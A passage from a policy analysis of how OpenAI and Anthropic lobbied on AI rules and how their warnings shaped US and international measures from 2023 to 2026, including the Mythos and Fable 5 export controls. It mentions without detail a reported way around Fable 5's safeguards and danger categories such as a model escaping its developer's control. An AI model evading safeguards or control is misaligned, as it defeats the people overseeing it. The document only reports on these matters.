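Anthropic, however, was sceptical of the talks. Gold and Wu reported in September that Democrats and AI safety groups were too, and that critics warned the bill might let the industry police itself. According to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk, disagreements with Anthropic put a deal on hold when the three senators were close to proposing a bill. If Anthropic was holding out for stronger testing, that was consistent with Amodei's 2023 testimony. The public could not check whether Anthropic wanted this, because nobody had published the draft or the company's comments on it.

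Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also raised concerns (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). In October, she released her own principles, which gave the federal government a role in testing models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to a few congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

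Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine frontier labs and their models, and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

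This blocking power is much narrower than the one Amodei recommended in 2023. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fail the safety tests he wanted, but the government might struggle to prove, as the draft requires, that an attack was imminent. The power would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that it threatened $1 billion in damage.

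Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. After the June order against its two best models, Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to limit when officials could block a release. It could also reasonably argue that officials should have to meet a clear standard, to keep them from punishing a company for political reasons.

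Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented policies it had openly supported since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had wanted to see those ideas written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. For example, Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development were so new that the company had not yet worked out whether they could become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this explanation but rejected it, arguing that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so it should not start from such a weak position.

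Mowshowitz's objection is persuasive because negotiations often start from the first draft. If Anthropic wanted a stronger law, it had little reason to offer senators a weaker one. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was soon on the defensive, and Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it had promised to revise the draft.

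### Lobbying and campaign money

Both companies spent more on federal lobbying as Congress gave AI more attention. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for.

Election spending has been much larger. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. The group wanted a single national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law.

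Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so OpenAI should not get all the blame for the donations. Still, by September 2026, OpenAI was listing the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported, even though Brockman, its president, had funded a campaign against the law's author. The couple also gave $25 million in 2025 to a super PAC supporting President Trump, who wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

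In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. This donation matched Amodei's public position better than Brockman's donations matched Altman's 2023 call for regulation. It does not prove that Anthropic would accept any particular rule, since a company can fund candidates who favour regulation and then lobby them over the details.

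### Judging sincerity from these positions

| Proposed rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Compared with their leaders' 2023 testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Sought exemptions for general-purpose models | Not in the records Time published | OpenAI lobbied mostly before Altman testified, and about weaker models |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then cautiously favoured it | Both wanted less from California than their leaders had asked of Congress |
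| SB 53, 2025 | Asked for other ways to comply; backed it after it became law | Endorsed it before the final vote | The law cannot block a release, and OpenAI's request would have weakened it |
| Pre-emption, 2025 | Wanted protection from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | OpenAI's plan dropped licensing; Anthropic's alternative required only transparency |
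| Senate talks, 2026 | Most supportive lab | Sceptical; later circulated its own draft | The Senate bill could block releases; Anthropic's draft would do so only in extreme cases |

Opposing one bill is weak evidence of insincerity. Several members of Congress believed that AI might cause a catastrophe and still thought California's bill was a bad one. OpenAI's record from 2024 to mid-2025 is more troubling. The company repeatedly said it wanted federal regulation, but it resisted binding state rules and did not propose a federal bill with comparable duties. A company that wanted no binding rules could have acted in much the same way.

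Support is also weak evidence when a company gives up little by offering it. Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 required, and OpenAI backed the law when it could no longer stop it. OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 to models in training is stronger evidence, since the change would have covered the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban is also stronger evidence, because Amodei opposed much of his own industry while the outcome was uncertain, though he did not have to accept any new duties to do so.

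OpenAI may have changed its position in 2026 because it feared its own models, because of the public reaction to the break-ins, or because it calculated that regulation was now inevitable. Its public positions are consistent with all three explanations. Executives at the same company may also disagree, so Brockman's donations are poor evidence of what Altman believes.

Much of the best evidence came from documents the companies had not published. Time obtained OpenAI's European white paper through a freedom of information request, and Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill without the company's help. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so nobody can use it to get the comments that OpenAI and Anthropic sent to the senators.

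## Which rules followed, and what did the warnings contribute?

Governments took several steps on AI after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warned them, but this does not prove that the warnings caused them. The case for influence is stronger if a rule resembles what a witness proposed, if its drafters credited the witness, and if nothing else explains the rule equally well.

The steps also differed in force. Most were proposals or voluntary promises, and only two in the table legally bound a frontier lab.

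| Outcome | Date | Force | Resemblance to what the leaders wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary | Testing before release, but no licence |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Proposal | Close to Altman's licence, but covered GPT-4 |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | Binding duty to report | A computing threshold and safety tests, but no power to block a model |
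| Senate AI roadmap | May 2024 | Proposal | Slight |
| Trump's executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary | Close to the companies' 2025 requests for government testing |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Binding on one company | A power to block a model, without the process Anthropic wanted |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Voluntary | Outside testing and incident alerts, but no common limits |

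The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted less than 15 months, and the export controls lasted 18 days. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act still bind both companies.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models before release. The tests would cover biological and cyber dangers, and outside experts would carry out some of them. The companies also promised to protect unreleased models from theft and to share information about risks.

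Amodei's Senate testimony cannot have led to these promises, because he testified four days after the companies made them. Altman had testified in May and had given senators the example of a model that can copy itself, one of the abilities the companies agreed to test for. But the Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 for similar abilities, so officials could have got the idea elsewhere.

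The White House meeting on 4 May is more likely to have influenced the commitments, because they covered all three subjects in the meeting's published summary. The public record does not show whether the companies or the officials first suggested them. Some resemblance was inevitable, because the companies had to agree to the wording. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and they set no penalty for a company that broke them.

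### The licensing framework

Altman's proposal had its clearest effect in the Senate. The law firm Pillsbury reported that Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency at the May hearing, and that their positions echoed Altman's testimony.

Some of these senators had wanted a technology regulator before Altman testified, though, so he added an industry leader's support to an existing idea. Two days after the hearing, Welch and Michael Bennet reintroduced Bennet's 2022 bill to create such a regulator. Graham had been working with Elizabeth Warren on a bill to require licences for the largest online platforms. Schumer had announced in April that he was drafting AI legislation.

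Blumenthal and Hawley, who had run the hearings where Altman and Amodei testified, published a one-page framework for legislation on 8 September. It proposed that an independent body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Licences would depend on testing before release, risk management and incident reporting. The proposal was close to what Altman had told Kennedy he wanted.

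The senators also departed from his plan. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, although Altman had said the models of that time should not need one. Their framework would have let people sue over harm from AI, as Hawley had suggested, and barred the regulator's staff from having conflicts of interest, which addressed the fear of regulatory capture. Marcus and Bengio had also asked for licences, and Microsoft had proposed them in May, so the framework is good evidence that the hearings influenced the senators but weaker evidence of Altman's own influence.

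Congress never turned the framework into a licensing law. In September 2025, the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them.

### Biden's executive order and its repeal

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 went further than the commitments because it used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from companies. A company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft of the model, and its safety test results. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

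The order's threshold was based on computing power, the option Altman had called easiest in May. Its definition of a dangerous model covered help with biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evading human control, all of which Altman or Amodei had raised with the Senate. But the order did not require permission to train or release a model, so a company could report an alarming test result and still go ahead.

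The White House said the order built on the voluntary commitments, which 15 companies had joined by then, so the companies had some influence on it. That December, Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped shape the reporting requirements. RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had warned the Senate about biological weapons before either chief executive testified. The order also directed agencies to strengthen screening of synthetic DNA purchases, a practice the government had issued guidance on in 2010.

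Biden also had more personal reasons for concern. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI at Camp David and found plenty more to worry about. The testimony was one of many warnings that reached the White House that year, and the order's drafters have not singled it out in any public account.

Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Three days later, he issued another that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The companies' warnings had not created enough support in Congress to put the reporting duty into law, so Trump could remove it without Congress.

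### The Senate roadmap

The warnings had less influence on the roadmap that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024. Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. The senators took that figure from a national AI commission's 2021 report, published before ChatGPT existed.

The senators did ask Senate committees to support an approach to risk that focused on what models can do, with standard tests and audits. That resembles the threshold Altman preferred, and he had attended the first of the forums on which the senators based the roadmap, but more than 150 people took part in those forums. The executives helped to attract attention to the forums, but the roadmap left out most of their specific requests and proposed no licence or new agency.

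### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Anthropic's warning about Mythos had a much quicker effect than any testimony. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, writes that the Trump administration staunchly favoured innovation until Anthropic unveiled the model in early April. Someone from national security told him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also traces the June order to the April announcement. The two sources agree on the cause even though Rinehart was writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the Center for American Progress is left-leaning.

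heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of leading technology companies about a week before the limited release. Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell then called Wall Street leaders to a meeting in Washington, according to the Miami Herald. One of RTÉ's sources said the meeting was meant to ensure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems.

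By 17 April, Amodei had met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The warning had made officials want to use the model as well as control it.

On 19 May, the White House's cyber office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump was due to sign it two days later. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks phoned him with objections. Sacks reportedly raised the industry's concern that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up.

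Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The text, which appears in the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the process in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
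3. The developer and the government choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

The order also states that this section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for AI models. Altman had asked for a mandatory licence in 2023, but the voluntary arrangement closely resembles what Clark and Altman were asking for by 2025 and early June 2026, which was government testing without a requirement for approval.

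Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with the government over the previous ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. It listed two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. This is Anthropic's own account, but the meetings in April and May support it. There is no comparable evidence that any chief executive helped draft the 2023 rules.

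The order's tests cover hacking, the danger Anthropic had described in its briefings on Mythos. They do not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which Amodei had emphasised under questioning in Congress and both men had discussed with world leaders. A private warning about one existing model seems to have influenced the administration more than three years of public warnings about future ones.

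Others were also pushing for similar measures. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the Commerce Department already had testing agreements with frontier labs, and that Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had earlier called for a similar trial period. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory testing. Trump did not simply adopt their request, which was stricter than anything in the order.

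Industry's clearest effect on the order's wording was to weaken it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the May draft with the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allowed 30. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought the order was otherwise practically unchanged. BGR did not identify the companies that wanted 14 days, so the change cannot be attributed to OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

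### What officials knew before they acted against Anthropic

Ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model. Anthropic had added strong safeguards to Fable 5 so that it could offer the product to the public, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected organisations.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstruct the dispute from the accounts of people on several sides. The timeline combines these with Anthropic's account and the law firm Jones Walker's report of the action on 30 April.

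| Date | What officials learned or did |
|---|---|
| Before the April preview | Anthropic briefed them on Mythos's offensive and defensive abilities |
| 30 April | The administration blocked an expansion of access to Mythos |
| Some weeks before Fable 5's launch | Officials approved 111 more organisations for access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others |
| Before 9 June | Anthropic told them several times that it would release Fable 5, and they did not object, according to a source close to the company |
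| 11 June | Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards; at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the export control directive |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
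| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and public access returned the next day |

The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality reliably, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

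Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated. The source said officials would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the fault or pause access. Officials had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's staff may have been right about the technical evidence and still misjudged how worried officials were.

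### Did Anthropic's warning lead to restrictions on Anthropic?

The warning very probably contributed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos only to a small group in April because it considered the model's hacking abilities too risky for wide distribution. Bessent then led the administration's response because of the possible threat to banks. When Amazon found a fault in a product based on Mythos, officials already considered the model a national security problem.

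An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This explains why officials were not persuaded that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results. They worried that the next fault might unlock Mythos's special abilities, even though Anthropic said that the narrow fault already found had not.

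Intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on government systems themselves, so officials did not rely entirely on Anthropic's description. Officials also had reasons to distrust the company that were unrelated to Amazon's report. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post story about the extra organisations on Anthropic's access list. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a company's access when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

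The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this dispute makes it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

The motive is even harder to judge because there was no formal process. Officials had no published threshold to apply and relied on export laws that Congress had not designed for this purpose. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* suggests that the administration's sudden swings show why a more stable system is needed.

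The warning was probably necessary for officials to act, but not sufficient. Without it, a minor fault in a two-day-old chatbot would probably not have reached the treasury secretary. But Anthropic had been warning officials about Mythos for more than two months before they took it offline, and they had let Fable 5 launch. Amazon's report, the dispute over access and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model voluntarily better explain why they acted on 12 June.

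### What this means for the capture charge

Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. But in June, the fear hurt Anthropic first. Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, lost its two best products while OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs.

This result counts against the idea that the warnings succeeded as a strategy for regulatory capture, though they may still have been a failed attempt at it. The result also does not prove that Anthropic was sincere, because the company did not choose the restrictions and fought them. Its statement on 12 June, the day it lost the models, is slightly better evidence of sincerity. In it, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

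Competitors were soon affected too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress, and the administration did not clear a broad release until July. The law still did not require approval, but OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that refused. The process lacked the published standards and independent audits that Altman had proposed three years earlier, when he asked senators for a licensing agency.

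Anthropic gave up some freedom in order to get its models back online. Rinehart quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols and releases for future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company had commercial reasons to settle the dispute, since open hostility could have disrupted its listing.

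The charge of regulatory capture becomes more plausible after the restoration, when Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a failure helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily people could find and use it. These are sensible criteria, and Anthropic invited other developers to join, but a company that writes the scale can make it suit its own safeguards.

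The largest labs also helped write the voluntary framework that Trump's order requested. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). The White House said it was consulting many more companies than those three. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework at the start of August but did not publish it, and that the order had already made the hacking tests classified.

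This gives insiders an advantage even though the framework is voluntary. A company that has seen the draft can plan a release around the government's review, while a smaller developer may not know whether its next model is covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and who could see it.

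There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for this secrecy, and Anthropic had called for transparent rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. But the arrangement can favour the companies that helped to write it. Publishing the parts of the framework that do not reveal how to attack computer systems would remove much of that advantage.

### After the UN session

The September 2026 speeches to the Security Council led to more declarations but no binding rules. The United States rejected a new global governance structure at the session, so countries that wanted one turned to voluntary agreements and other organisations.

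France launched the Paris Call on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

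The text resembles the requests of Altman and Amodei, who had both asked for common testing standards and a way to report incidents. But the French government had called the UN session because of the summer's break-ins, so it would have had reason to propose incident alerts even without the speeches. The executives contributed more clearly by signing, which put their companies' names behind the promises. However, the phrase "where appropriate" leaves them a lot of room to decide when to allow outside tests.

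On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had already supported a UN body for AI in July 2023, so Altman and Amodei did not persuade him of the need for one. His new appeal was more urgent because it set a deadline, but a secretary-general cannot compel governments to agree. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

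Britain provides the best evidence that the speeches helped an official make a case. Miliband cited the executives' warnings in the Council when he promised to seek global standards through the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named that plan the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

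The executives had also asked for disclosure and independent checks, but Britain had its own reasons to support them. It had hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 and set up an institute to test frontier models. The speeches may have made the compact easier to defend, but Britain would probably have sought something similar without them.

The G20, which includes the United States, works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Burnham could ask Parliament for a binding law without American agreement, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September. But he has indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
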